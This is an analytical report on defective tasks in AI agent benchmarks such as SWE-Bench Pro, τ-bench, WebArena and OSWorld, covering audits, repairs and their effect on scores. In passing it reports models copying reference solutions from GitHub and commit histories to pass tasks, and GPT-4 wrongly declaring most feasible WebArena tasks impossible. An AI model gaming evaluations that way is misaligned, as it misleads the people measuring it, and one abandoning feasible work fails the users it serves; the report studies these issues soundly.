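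Even so, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 after an audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter examined the statements, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In the agent-assisted review, AI agents ran the tests and searched the repository for conventions that might settle an apparent ambiguity, repeating this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the human review, each task went to five engineers, who judged it from the statement, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

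These are shares of the whole benchmark, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%. They may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

The reviews agreed less about what was wrong with a task. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels. The engineers also chose low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Low coverage leads to false passes rather than false failures. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

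Between the audits, OpenAI also renamed narrow tests to "overly strict tests" and wide tests to "underspecified prompts". The second change moves the fault from the tests to the task statement. In February, sympy-18199 was classed as having defective tests, but under the July definitions the same unchanged task has a defective statement. The two audits therefore give different answers about how often statements are to blame, and any comparison between them should combine the two categories first.

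### Why agents pass some of the broken tasks

The best score that OpenAI reports for SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. A model with that score fails about 144 of the 731 tasks, which is fewer than either review judged broken. Low-coverage tests don't explain this, because the number of broken tasks is still higher without them:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
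| Judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Other defects | about 170 | about 180 |
| Tasks failed at a score of 80.3% | about 144 | about 144 |
| Other defects, but passed (minimum) | about 26 | about 36 |

The last row assumes that the model solved every sound task. If it failed some of them, it must have passed that many more broken tasks.

One reason is that agents often happen to choose the solution that an overly strict test accepts. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged four supposedly sound tasks because the tests required an arbitrary choice, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. Nearly all the top submissions had passed these tasks. Models learn from code similar to that in these projects, so they may well share the developers' habits.

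Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copied reference solution passes the hidden tests however arbitrary they are. If the model that scored 80.3% could also reach these solutions, copying may explain many of its passes on broken tasks.

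The reviewers may also have been too harsh. The engineers had read the reference solution, which can make a reasonable task statement look vague, as in the 2024 screening. The agents that searched the repositories found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, which would make sense if some of the details missing from the statements could be found in the existing code.

For all these reasons, the number of broken tasks can't stand in for the number of false failures.

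### Whether the requirements say too much

Critics of SWE-Bench Pro also complain that its requirements give away too much of the solution. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official page, describes them as giving enough context to reproduce the reference solution "without prescribing an implementation". But in one example from Deng and colleagues' own paper, where the task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalog, the requirements specify which files to change, a function called `stage_from_google_books`, and the use of `Batch.add_items` to save the results. An agent that follows these instructions is unlikely to fail because it chose the wrong name, but it also has much less to work out. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this setting measures whether an agent can implement a detailed request rather than resolve an ambiguous one.

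Scale AI's reply came in October 2026, in the form of a revised benchmark. Dan and colleagues combined automated audits with 404 hours of work by 23 engineers, then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. That is 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's figure, but more than half of the changes concern the grading software or the environment:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
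| Tests require something the statement omits | 119 | 22 |
| Statement contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Statement gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Omissions and contradictions together affect 156 tasks, or 21%. OpenAI's two reviews give similar figures, 23% and 25%, when low-coverage tests are excluded. The figures agree less closely than they appear to, because 94 of the 119 repaired omissions came from a final pass over the whole benchmark, and many of those repairs add a detail that agents may have been getting right anyway.

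The complaint about the requirements is fair for some tasks. One statement, from the email program Tutanota, told the agent which function to edit and which block of error-handling code to change in it. Dan and colleagues replaced this with a description of the error that users of the function should receive. They also treated very long requirements as a warning sign, because these often transcribed the reference solution. But the flags that the engineers rejected most often were those claiming that a statement gave away the solution, and only 22 tasks ended up in that category, compared with 141 that left something out. The engineers did not object to requirements that described behavior the tests check, so a critic who wants agents to work out more for themselves would count more than 22.

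Dan and colleagues added a check for the repaired statements that the earlier benchmarks lacked. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text. The team released the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is direct evidence that someone can complete the task with the information given.

One repaired task comes from vuls, a vulnerability scanner. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac, including one whose name can't be read. The original task statement required agents to preserve names exactly, so they reported that application as `Sample.app`. The hidden test accepted only `Sample`, so every run failed. Once the statement included an instruction to remove the extension, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tested solved the task.

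The grading software could also reject a correct solution even when the task statement and tests were sound. In 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, the agent edited a data file that the hidden tests also changed. The old software couldn't apply its own change on top of the agent's, so it recorded a failure.

Some of these defects were found only because Dan and colleagues had a language model read each failed run and decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. This exposed 39 defective tasks that a comparison of statements, tests and reference solutions had missed. Deng and colleagues had also used a language model to explain failures on the original benchmark, but its categories were mistakes such as a wrong solution, a syntax error or an incorrect file, plus "other", with none for a defective task. The model would most likely have classified a run that reported `Sample.app` as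 a wrong solution.

On the 642 tasks of the revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scores 87.2%. This suggests that defects in the old version caused many of the failures that strong agents still had on it. The scores on the two versions can't be compared directly, because Dan and colleagues removed 89 tasks, added information to others and tested newer models. They cut off access to GitHub during the runs, but models may still have memorized the solutions in training.

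### Benchmarks written from scratch

After the July audit, OpenAI advised having experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing models. This would avoid statements and tests that come from a conversation between a project's developers, but it doesn't guarantee complete statements. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark with purpose-written statements that its creators had reviewed, and classified 29 of its 113 tasks (25.7%) as underspecified. That rate is not comparable with OpenAI's, because *TestJack* counts a requirement as ambiguous if the statement omits it and most models that pass the task ignore it. Since models can ignore such a requirement and still pass the official tests, the omission does not by itself cause a false failure.

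In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A reader could then see whether an agent lost points on tasks that reviewers had already found defective.

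## Corrected answer keys and rerun agents in τ-bench

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) corrected τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and called the result τ-Bench Verified. They ran the same three models on the old and new versions, whereas SWE-Bench Pro has no scores for the same models before and after its repair.

### Vague scenarios and wrong keys

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every τ-bench task by hand. They judged the simulated user's instructions, a hidden scenario for each task, to be underspecified in 31 of the 50 airline tasks (62%) and 53 of the 115 retail tasks (46%). Their paper's appendix also lists corrected answer keys for 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks.

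The defects capped scores at an estimated 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks, so even a perfect agent would fail the equivalent of 15 airline tasks and 9 retail tasks. Many more tasks have underspecified instructions, but they don't all lower the cap because an agent can often pass them by luck.

In some tasks, for example, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. If the agent asks which card to use, the simulated user has to make up an answer, so even a perfect agent passes only some of the time.

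One of the wrong keys concerns a delayed flight. The customer complains about the delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, yet the original key requires a $150 certificate, so an agent has to break the policy to pass. Correcting the key lowers the score of any model that had been issuing the certificate.

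In a retail task, the customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version available. The shop's policy requires the new item to be a different option of the same product, but the original answer key exchanges item 8069050545 for itself. An agent that correctly chooses the cheapest alternative, item 3609437808, fails because its final database doesn't match the one produced by the key. To pass, it would have to break the policy. The appendix corrects the same error in two other retail keys, for an e-reader and a pair of boots.

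### Scores on the old and new versions

Cuadron and colleagues ran each model three times on every task. The paper also proposes a safeguard for agents, but these are the scores without it:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, original | 45.3% | 51.3% | 49.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 78.9% | 72.1% | 58.5% |
| Fall in airline failure rate | 61% | 43% | 18% |
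| Retail, original | 77.1% | 73.3% | 64.3% |
| Retail, corrected | 81.4% | 82.3% | 66.9% |
| Fall in retail failure rate | 19% | 34% | 7% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks, and its failure rate there fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. This 61% relative drop equals the share of its original failures that were false only if the corrections did nothing except remove false failures, which is doubtful for several reasons.

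### How far chance and the set-up explain the rise

Airline scores are imprecise because there are only 50 tasks. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark implementations hosted by the UK government, reports a standard error of 7.1 points for GPT-5 with one run of each airline task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Running each task three times lowers this to between 4 and 7 points, depending on how similar the results are across runs of the same task.

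The three original airline scores lie within 6 points of each other, which is too close to rank the models. GPT-5's 6.8-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on the corrected tasks could also be due to chance, as could Qwen3-Thinking's 9.2-point rise. GPT-5's 33.6-point rise is much too large to be chance. Its shift from 4 points behind Qwen3-Thinking to 20 points ahead is probably not chance either.

However, GPT-5's starting score of 45.3% looks unusually low. Inspect Evals reports 58.0% for it on the τ²-bench airline tasks and cites 62.5% from the benchmark's own leaderboard. These scores should be roughly comparable with the 45.3% from Cuadron and colleagues, who say τ²-bench kept the defects in these tasks.

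Cuadron and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the simulated user and stopped each run after 30 turns, whereas Inspect Evals used GPT-4.1 and set no limit on messages. The leaderboard allowed 100 messages. If vague scenarios made the conversations longer, a short limit may have hurt GPT-5 more on the original tasks.

A corrected score of 78.9% would mean that GPT-5's failure rate fell by 50% if it started from 58.0%, or by 44% if it started from 62.5%. These figures are only a rough check, because a looser limit might also have raised the corrected score.

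### Whether the estimated ceilings fit

The scores can also be checked against the ceilings of 70% and 92%. Suppose that agents always fail the defective tasks, and that once these are repaired they are as hard as the rest. Then

corrected score ≈ original score / ceiling

For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, this gives 51.3 / 0.70, or 73.3%, which is close to the actual 72.1%. The results for all three models are as follows:

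| | Airline, predicted | Airline, actual | Retail, predicted | Retail, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 78.9% | 83.8% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.3% | 72.1% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 70.4% | 58.5% | 69.9% | 66.9% |

The retail predictions are all within about 3 points of the actual scores, so the 92% ceiling is enough to explain them. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 14 points above its prediction and Qwen3-Thinking scored 12 points below its own.

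The low starting score may account for GPT-5's extra gain. With an original score of 58.0% or 62.5%, the formula predicts 83% or 89%, which leaves no extra gain. Qwen3-Thinking may have lost some false passes, for instance if it had been issuing forbidden certificates. The paper doesn't give results for individual tasks, so this is a guess.

### Whether the corrected tasks are easier

A clearer scenario could also have made a task easier than its writer intended. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) discusses this risk for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The company Z.ai had repaired 11 tasks whose instructions didn't match their tests, usually by adding the test's requirement to the instruction. Terminal-Bench's developers more often loosened the test, because stating the requirement gives the agent part of the solution.

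The risk is smaller in τ-bench, where the extra detail goes into the simulated user's scenario. If the scenario now names the right credit card, the agent must still notice that there are two cards and ask which one is right. But the simulated user may mention the card unprompted, and then the agent would not need to notice or ask.

Corrections could also make the benchmark easier by letting an agent pass more tasks by doing nothing. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating checks for agent tasks, reports that nearly half of the airline tasks in τ²-bench have a reference solution that leaves the database unchanged. In the appendix to *SABER*, four corrected airline keys no longer change the database. But four others now change it when the originals didn't, so the corrections didn't make it easier overall to pass by doing nothing.

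Cuadron and colleagues don't report a run with the corrected keys and the old scenarios, which would have shown how much of the rise came from each change. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark with its own repairs, compares scores separately for repaired and unmodified tasks, so a difference caused by something other than the repairs should appear in both groups. Strong models scored substantially higher on the repaired tasks than on the old versions, which *J-tau* attributes to invalid tasks that had capped the scores. The comparison can't show whether a repaired task is now fair or too easy.

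### The auditors' own method

*SABER* is mainly about a safeguard of the same name. Cuadron and colleagues found that wrong changes to the database predict failure much better than wrong lookups, so their safeguard has the agent ask the user to confirm each change. It also repeats the relevant rules just before the change and filters the conversation history.

Researchers testing a method have an interest in a benchmark on which it does well. The safeguard's gains were larger on the corrected tasks in only four of the paper's six comparisons, although the paper claims they are consistently larger. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, the gain shrank from 17.3 points on the original tasks to 3.1 on the corrected ones.

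This conflict of interest probably didn't inflate the scores without the safeguard, since high scores would leave less room for the safeguard to improve them. It more likely influenced which answer keys the auditors considered wrong.

### Corrections that are open to dispute

One airline customer claims that someone already approved a cancellation over the phone. In the original key, the agent looks up the reservation but doesn't cancel it. The corrected key adds the cancellation, to reflect "the user's prior approval". But looking up the reservation shows only that it exists, and the customer may be lying.

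For a different task, the same appendix cites a rule that agents should cancel a booking only after confirming that it qualifies, for example because the customer has insurance. The original task seems to test whether a customer can talk the agent out of following that rule. If so, the correction replaced a correct answer key with a wrong one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) has a stricter rubric, which attributes a failed run to the benchmark only if the agent complied with the policy and reasonably satisfied the user. An agent that refused to cancel on the customer's word alone would arguably have complied.

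Another customer wants to fly to a different airport. The original key changes the existing reservation, while the corrected one cancels it and makes a new booking. Cuadron and colleagues justify this by calling a cancellation "often safer" and a direct change "brittle", which are preferences rather than rules. A better reason would be the requirement, which they mention elsewhere, that a changed reservation keep its origin and destination. But the corrected key is valid only if the existing booking qualifies for cancellation, and the appendix doesn't establish that it does.

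A third correction involves a customer with a basic economy ticket who insists on cancelling. In the original key, the agent upgrades the ticket to economy. In the new one, the agent upgrades it to business class so that it can then be cancelled, although the corrected actions in the appendix include no cancellation. It is also debatable whether an agent should help a customer buy an upgrade just to get around the cancellation rules.

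Five airline corrections remove a cancellation from the answer key because the agent would be making it too early. In one of them, a customer has two flights on the same day and wants to cancel one. Cuadron and colleagues object that the original key cancels a particular booking before the customer has confirmed which one. But the key specifies only the final database, so an agent that asks the customer and then cancels the right booking would fail against the corrected key. The correction works only if the rewritten scenario also has the customer keep both flights. The objection closely resembles the idea behind the safeguard, that an agent should confirm a change before making it, so the auditors' theory may have influenced them here.

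At least 10 of the 42 corrections, eight in retail and two in airline, shouldn't affect scores. They only allow the same changes in a different sequence, or replace or remove lookups and calculations. One correction allows an agent to cancel two orders in either sequence. Cuadron and colleagues write that the original key penalized agents that chose the other sequence, but both sequences end in the same database.

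This helps reconcile the ceilings with the length of the list. If all 18 retail keys were impossible to match, the retail ceiling would be 84%. Excluding the eight harmless entries leaves 10 keys and a ceiling of 91%, close to the paper's estimate of 92%.

The disputable corrections don't overturn the main result. On a 50-task benchmark, one wrong key changes a score by at most 2 points, and the certificate and the self-exchange are plainly errors. But GPT-5's corrected score of 78.9% depends partly on judgments that another auditor might reverse.

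### Dropping the defective tasks

A benchmark developer can avoid such judgments by removing the tasks. Princeton's HAL, a project that runs agents on many benchmarks, scores them on 26 airline tasks and excludes 24. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys for the same number of tasks, and HAL's *Benchmark* page for the clean subset cites their paper. The page mentions vague scenarios, keys that contradict the policy, keys with the wrong passenger details, and tasks that are impossible because they refer to dates in the past.

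HAL publishes scores for 13 agents on both versions:

| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Median | 47.2% | 65.4% |
| Mean | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Lowest score | 21.3% | 32.1% |

The mean rises by 17.6 points, similar to Claude Sonnet 4's gain from corrected tasks. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also widens, from 37.5 points to 51. Tasks that no agent can pass reduce the difference in scores between good and bad agents, which may be why the three models in Cuadron and colleagues' original airline runs scored so similarly.

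The two means also show how agents did on the excluded tasks. If p is the pass rate on these 24 tasks, and both columns come from the same runs, then

50 × 44.4% = 26 × 62.0% + 24 × p

so p is about 25%. These tasks make up 48% of the benchmark but account for roughly 64% of the failures. The pass rate also fits the ceiling of 70%. If 15 of the 24 tasks were impossible and agents passed the other nine as often as they passed the clean tasks, p would be 23%.

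Agents would have failed some of these tasks even with a correct key, so it doesn't follow that 64% of the failures were false. The excluded tasks may also have been harder to begin with, since a request that involves several bookings and payment methods gives the task writer more chances to make a mistake.

Defective tasks distort measures of reliability as well as average scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares several of these measures on the original airline tasks and the clean subset. On the clean subset, nearly all agents improved in safety and in predictability, which covers how well an agent's confidence matches its results. The gain in predictability makes sense, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. Agents fail a task with an impossible key every time,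 which counts as consistent behavior.

Dropping a task requires less certainty than correcting it, because a mistaken correction penalizes every agent that gets the task right. If HAL excluded the phone approval task by mistake, it lost only one sound task. But dropping tasks also makes scores less precise. With 26 tasks instead of 50, the standard error of a score near 50% rises from 7.1 to 9.8 points for a single run of each task, and each task is worth almost 4 points.

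*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a repaired benchmark in which agents build data pipelines, removed individual columns of data instead of whole tasks. Its auditors found 30 columns, spread across 24 tasks, whose stored values appeared to be wrong. When they asked human experts for the right values, pairs of experts agreed only 57.8% of the time, so the auditors removed those columns, which made up 1.2% of the total. τ-bench could similarly ignore a disputed field when it compares databases. If the scenario doesn't specify which card to use, for instance, the scoring program could check the refund and disregard the payment method.

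### What τ³-bench changed

Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, fixed errors in the older airline, retail and telecom tasks when it released τ³-bench in March 2026. In its announcement, Sierra credits many of the fixes to outside audits, especially Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified, a corrected version of τ²-bench. Other fixes came from users, including several from Anthropic.

The *tau3 bench* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. The wiki article *Τ-bench*, which summarizes the maintainers' notes, reports fixes to 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks. If both sources count fixes the same way, at least 22 were to the new banking tasks.

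According to the wiki article, the maintainers corrected answer keys that contradicted the policy and fixed exchanges of an item for itself. They added missing preferences, such as a reason for a cancellation, and instructions for what the customer should do if a search finds nothing. Some scenarios had referred to payment methods that weren't in the customer's record. The maintainers also closed loopholes that let an agent reach the target database by an unintended route.

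They changed far fewer retail tasks than the 53 whose instructions Cuadron and colleagues had called underspecified. They may have missed some, or decided that an agent could ask for the missing detail or that the detail didn't affect the final database.

When the maintainers reran several models, airline scores rose by about 14 to 20 points, and retail changes ranged from a small drop to a gain of about 5.5 points. In Cuadron and colleagues' runs, airline scores rose by 9 to 34 points and retail scores by 3 to 9. Both sets of runs show a large effect on airline tasks and a small one on retail tasks, but GPT-5's airline gain of 33.6 points is well above any gain the maintainers found. A gain of 14 to 20 points is probably a better guide for a strong model. The two results aren't fully independent, because Sierra adopted many of Amazon's corrections.

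*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined τ³-bench's code changes and counted 29 altered airline tasks, two more than the maintainers' notes list. Its own audit had found seven airline tasks in which the policy permits more than one reading, and all seven are among the 29. If the maintainers had picked 29 airline tasks at random, the chance of including all seven would be 1.6%, so both groups evidently saw problems in these tasks.

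Sierra repaired these tasks by changing the customer's instructions or the expected actions, but left the policy unchanged. In tasks 32 and 45, the same policy clause determines whether a customer may use a certain workaround. The corrected benchmark requires the agent to permit it in task 32 and refuse it in task 45. An agent that interprets the clause consistently can pass both tasks only if something in the conversation justifies the difference. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* recommends clarifying the policy so that agents and later annotators don't have to work out what the maintainers intended for each task.

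## Repaired tasks in web and desktop benchmarks

Unlike in τ-bench, an agent in WebArena has no one to ask about a vague request. *WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks. It kept the original websites but clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired checks that didn't fit the task. The software company ServiceNow maintains the revised benchmark.

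### Changes to the wording and to the scoring

Some of WebArena's faults are in its stored answers and checking programs rather than in the wording of its requests. A project page on Ecosyste.ms lists corrections by Minghao Chen, a doctoral student who maintains his own version of the benchmark. In one task, the agent must count a user's comments that have more downvotes than upvotes, and the stored answer was 0 when it should have been 1. In two others, the agent must upvote the newest post in a forum, but the checking program looked at the hottest post.

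Other entries on the list do concern wording. One task asks for a new forum with the description "Cat parents & plan lovers", where the writer meant "plant lovers". An agent might copy the typo or correct it, and a check for the exact description accepts only one version. Another task names a "games" forum although the site has only a "gaming" forum. Chen lists this as an error too, but an agent that looks through the site can work out which forum the user meant.

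The repairs in WebArena Verified divide in a similar way:

| Repair | Changes what the agent is told | Changes the scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearer instructions | Yes | No |
| A stated format for the answer | Yes | Yes |
| A structured reply with a status code | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected reference answers | No | Yes |
| Comparison by type of data, such as dates or currency | No | Yes |
| Checks of recorded network traffic | No | Yes |

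Only the first three can fix an underspecified statement. The program now compares answers by data type instead of searching for matching strings. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the agent has to report monthly order counts. Its reply mixes "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the program converts them all to full month names before comparing them with the key. The program also checks network recordings for the pages the agent opened and the changes it submitted, so it no longer has to find this evidence on a web page whose layout may change.

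The structured reply also requires the agent to classify its work as retrieving data, changing something or navigating to a page. ServiceNow introduced this partly to stop false passes, since the old program could pass an agent that opened the right page but never retrieved the data. But it could also create false failures. For example, WebArena counts the original request "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating" as navigation, but an agent could reasonably open the chair's page, give its name and classify the task as retrieval. Unless the repaired statement makes clear which is wanted, the new rule would fail that agent over a classification that doesn't matter to the user.

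### One task before and after

Task 10 asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by car. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* explains that agents understood "full address" differently, which made their answers hard to score consistently. The repaired task has an extra field that specifies the format:

| | Original | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information requested | Full address | Name, state and zip code |
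| Form of the reply | Free text | A list with labeled fields |
| Example reply | A sentence with the street, town, county, state and zip code of Buffalo-Niagara International Airport | Niagara Falls International Airport, New York, 14304; Buffalo-Niagara International Airport, New York, 14225 |

The original example, which ServiceNow uses to illustrate the problem with formats, comes from an agent on the leaderboard. The agent named one airport, but the repaired example contains two. If both airports are within 60 km, the agent's answer was incomplete and should fail in any format, so an analyst who blamed the task's vague wording for the failure would have been wrong.

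The repaired version also requires less, because the agent no longer has to give the street or town. It doesn't remove another difficulty, which *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder set of tasks on the same kinds of website, discusses for a nearly identical request about airports within 30 km of a museum. WebArena's map can't easily find every airport within a given distance, so agents fall back on memory. That may be why the leaderboard agent missed an airport, and specifying the answer format would not have prevented it.

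### How many false failures the repairs removed

El Hattami and colleagues report that WebArena Verified reduces false negatives, meaning false failures, by about 11% for the one baseline agent they evaluated. Their abstract gives no base for this percentage, and the possible bases lead to very different conclusions. Suppose an agent properly completes 400 of the 812 tasks, and the original program wrongly fails 100 of those:

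| If the 11% is a share of | False failures removed | Rise in the agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original false failures | 11 | 1.4 points |
| The tasks the agent completed | 44 | 5.4 points |
| All tasks | 89 | 11.0 points |

Taken literally, a reduction of 11% would leave 89 of every 100 false failures in place, which would be a small improvement for a review of every task. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the original program undercounted success by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points on a 165-task subset of WebArena. The 11% is therefore more likely to be a difference between two rates, though the two studies used different agents and tasks. Either way, it combines changes to wording and scoring, so it can't be used to estimate how many WebArena tasks are underspecified.

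*WebChoreArena* gives a rough breakdown of defects by type. Its reviewers examined the 229 tasks that three agents had all failed, out of 684 tasks that excluded those on the map site. They judged about 134 of the 229 (58.5%) to be defective. In 75 tasks the fault was in the annotation, a category that includes both wrong answers and ambiguous descriptions. In the other 59 it was in the scoring. A typical scoring fault was to require an exact string without telling the agent to reply with only the answer.

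The 75 annotation errors account for 11.0% of the 684 tasks and the 59 scoring faults for 8.6%, or about 20% together. Like OpenAI's 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified, this total is a lower bound, because nobody reviewed the 455 tasks that at least one agent had passed. The share of underspecified statements is harder to determine, because some of the annotation errors are wrong answers and some of the scoring faults could be fixed by adding a sentence to the task statement.

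*WebChoreArena* concludes that scores on WebArena would level off at around 80%, and reports that newer models barely improved on it. On WebChoreArena's own tasks, the same models' scores rose from 23.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 36.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.3% for GPT-5. Defects can't be the only reason for the plateau on WebArena, because the three agents used to select tasks passed 455 of the 684 between them, so none of them can have scored above 66.5%, which is well below 80%.

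ServiceNow still revises the repaired tasks and gives each one a revision number. The hard subset has grown from 137 tasks in the abstract to 258 in the current software release, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), so two scores on "WebArena Verified Hard" may come from different sets of tasks.

### Requests that cannot be met

The WebArena tasks with the stored answer "N/A" are impossible on purpose. One asks for the contact number of an online shop that doesn't publish one. The success rates Zhou and colleagues report imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are of this kind.

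In their main experiments, the prompt told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. GPT-4 then wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, or about 426 of 776. It failed 709 feasible tasks in all, so about 60% of those failures ended this way. Zhou and colleagues blamed mainly the hint in the prompt, and ran the agents again without it. Converted into numbers of tasks, their results for the agents that reasoned step by step are:

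| | GPT-4, hint | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-3.5, hint | GPT-3.5, no hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible tasks solved (of 776) | 67 | 101 | 50 | 47 |
| Impossible tasks recognized (of 36) | 28 | 16 | 21 | 3 |
| Overall score | 11.70% | 14.41% | 8.75% | 6.16% |

Removing the hint raised the number of feasible tasks GPT-4 solved from 67 to 101. The gain of 34 is only 8% of the 426 tasks it had wrongly declared impossible. It may have solved more than 34 of those 426, because it may also have failed some tasks it had solved with the hint. But since it solved only 101 in total, it must have failed at least 325 of the 426 both times.

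The hint therefore caused some failures, but on most of these tasks GPT-4 gave up with the hint and failed in some other way without it. A table of failure causes that put 60% under "wrongly declared impossible" would correctly describe how the runs ended, but fixing that behavior would have turned few of them into successes.

The hint was also not a defect if the standard is what a competent person could work out. The five students, who had largely the same instructions, recognized every impossible task in their sample (seven, judging by their success rates) and completed 77.3% of the feasible ones. GPT-4 misjudged what was possible where people generally did not. But one sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4's score by 2.7 points and GPT-3.5's by 2.6 points in the opposite direction, so scores are comparable only if researchers use the same prompt.

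Agents can also earn credit for "N/A" too easily. An agent that gives up after one failed search scores the same as one that checks the whole site and establishes that the shop has no published number. With the hint, 21 of GPT-3.5's 71 passes were on impossible tasks, which make up only 4% of the benchmark.

WebArena Verified replaces "N/A" with status codes. The agent reports success or chooses from errors such as "not found", "permission denied", "action not allowed" and "data validation error". For the missing contact number, the natural choice is "not found". An agent that reports "permission denied" has misunderstood the obstacle, and the program can now distinguish the two responses. On a feasible task, the code also shows an analyst whether the agent gave a wrong answer or stopped because it thought it couldn't continue.

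The codes still leave some guesswork. ServiceNow's sample evaluation compares the task type, status and data, but not the agent's explanation of an error, so an agent that stops searching too early could still pass an impossible task by answering "not found". The codes may also overlap. If a site hides a button from users who lack permission to use it, either "permission denied" or "action not allowed" could be a reasonable answer. Because every reply has a field for errors, the format may also lead some agents to give up, as the old hint did.

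### Several right answers on a desktop computer

OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, also had disputes about which tasks were possible. Its developers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing it in April 2024, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and others still found about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months checking and fixing them. The 300 problems are pieces of feedback rather than tasks. They don't show what share of the benchmark was affected, because one task may have had several problems and a single website change may have broken several tasks.

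Some requests had an unclear scope. In the image editor GIMP, where an image can have several layers, a request to resize something could refer to one layer or the whole image. A request to fill "all blank cells" in a spreadsheet could cover every empty cell or only those inside a table.

In other tasks the request was clear enough but allowed several results. In one, the agent must join two CSV files (tables stored as text), but the instructions don't specify what to do with the header rows. If each file has a header and one line of data, the agent could keep both headers and produce four lines, or drop the second and produce three. XLANG Lab decided to give full marks for any valid way of joining them. Similarly, if a user wants double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, it doesn't matter whether the agent also changes the empty line between them.

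XLANG Lab mainly changed the scoring programs and reworded a task only when it had to, so that new scores would stay close to old ones. ServiceNow did the opposite when it repaired the airport task, by telling the agent which format to use. A scoring program that accepts several results leaves the agent with the same vague request a real user might make. But someone has to anticipate every acceptable result, and XLANG Lab says that even everyday tasks had more solutions than it expected.

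The same problem led the developers to mark some tasks as infeasible when they weren't. One task asked the agent to customize the background of VS Code, a code editor. The developers marked it infeasible because the built-in options weren't enough, but agents could do it with an extension. An agent that gave the user what they wanted by installing the extension would have failed, and one that refused would have passed. Another task asks the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a computer where it is already unavailable, and it's unclear whether the agent should report success or call the request infeasible.

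XLANG Lab settled some disputes by adding restrictions to the request, such as "using only built-in features". That restriction would make the VS Code request impossible and the old answer key correct. This makes the task fair but less natural, since few users would mind an extension that did what they asked.

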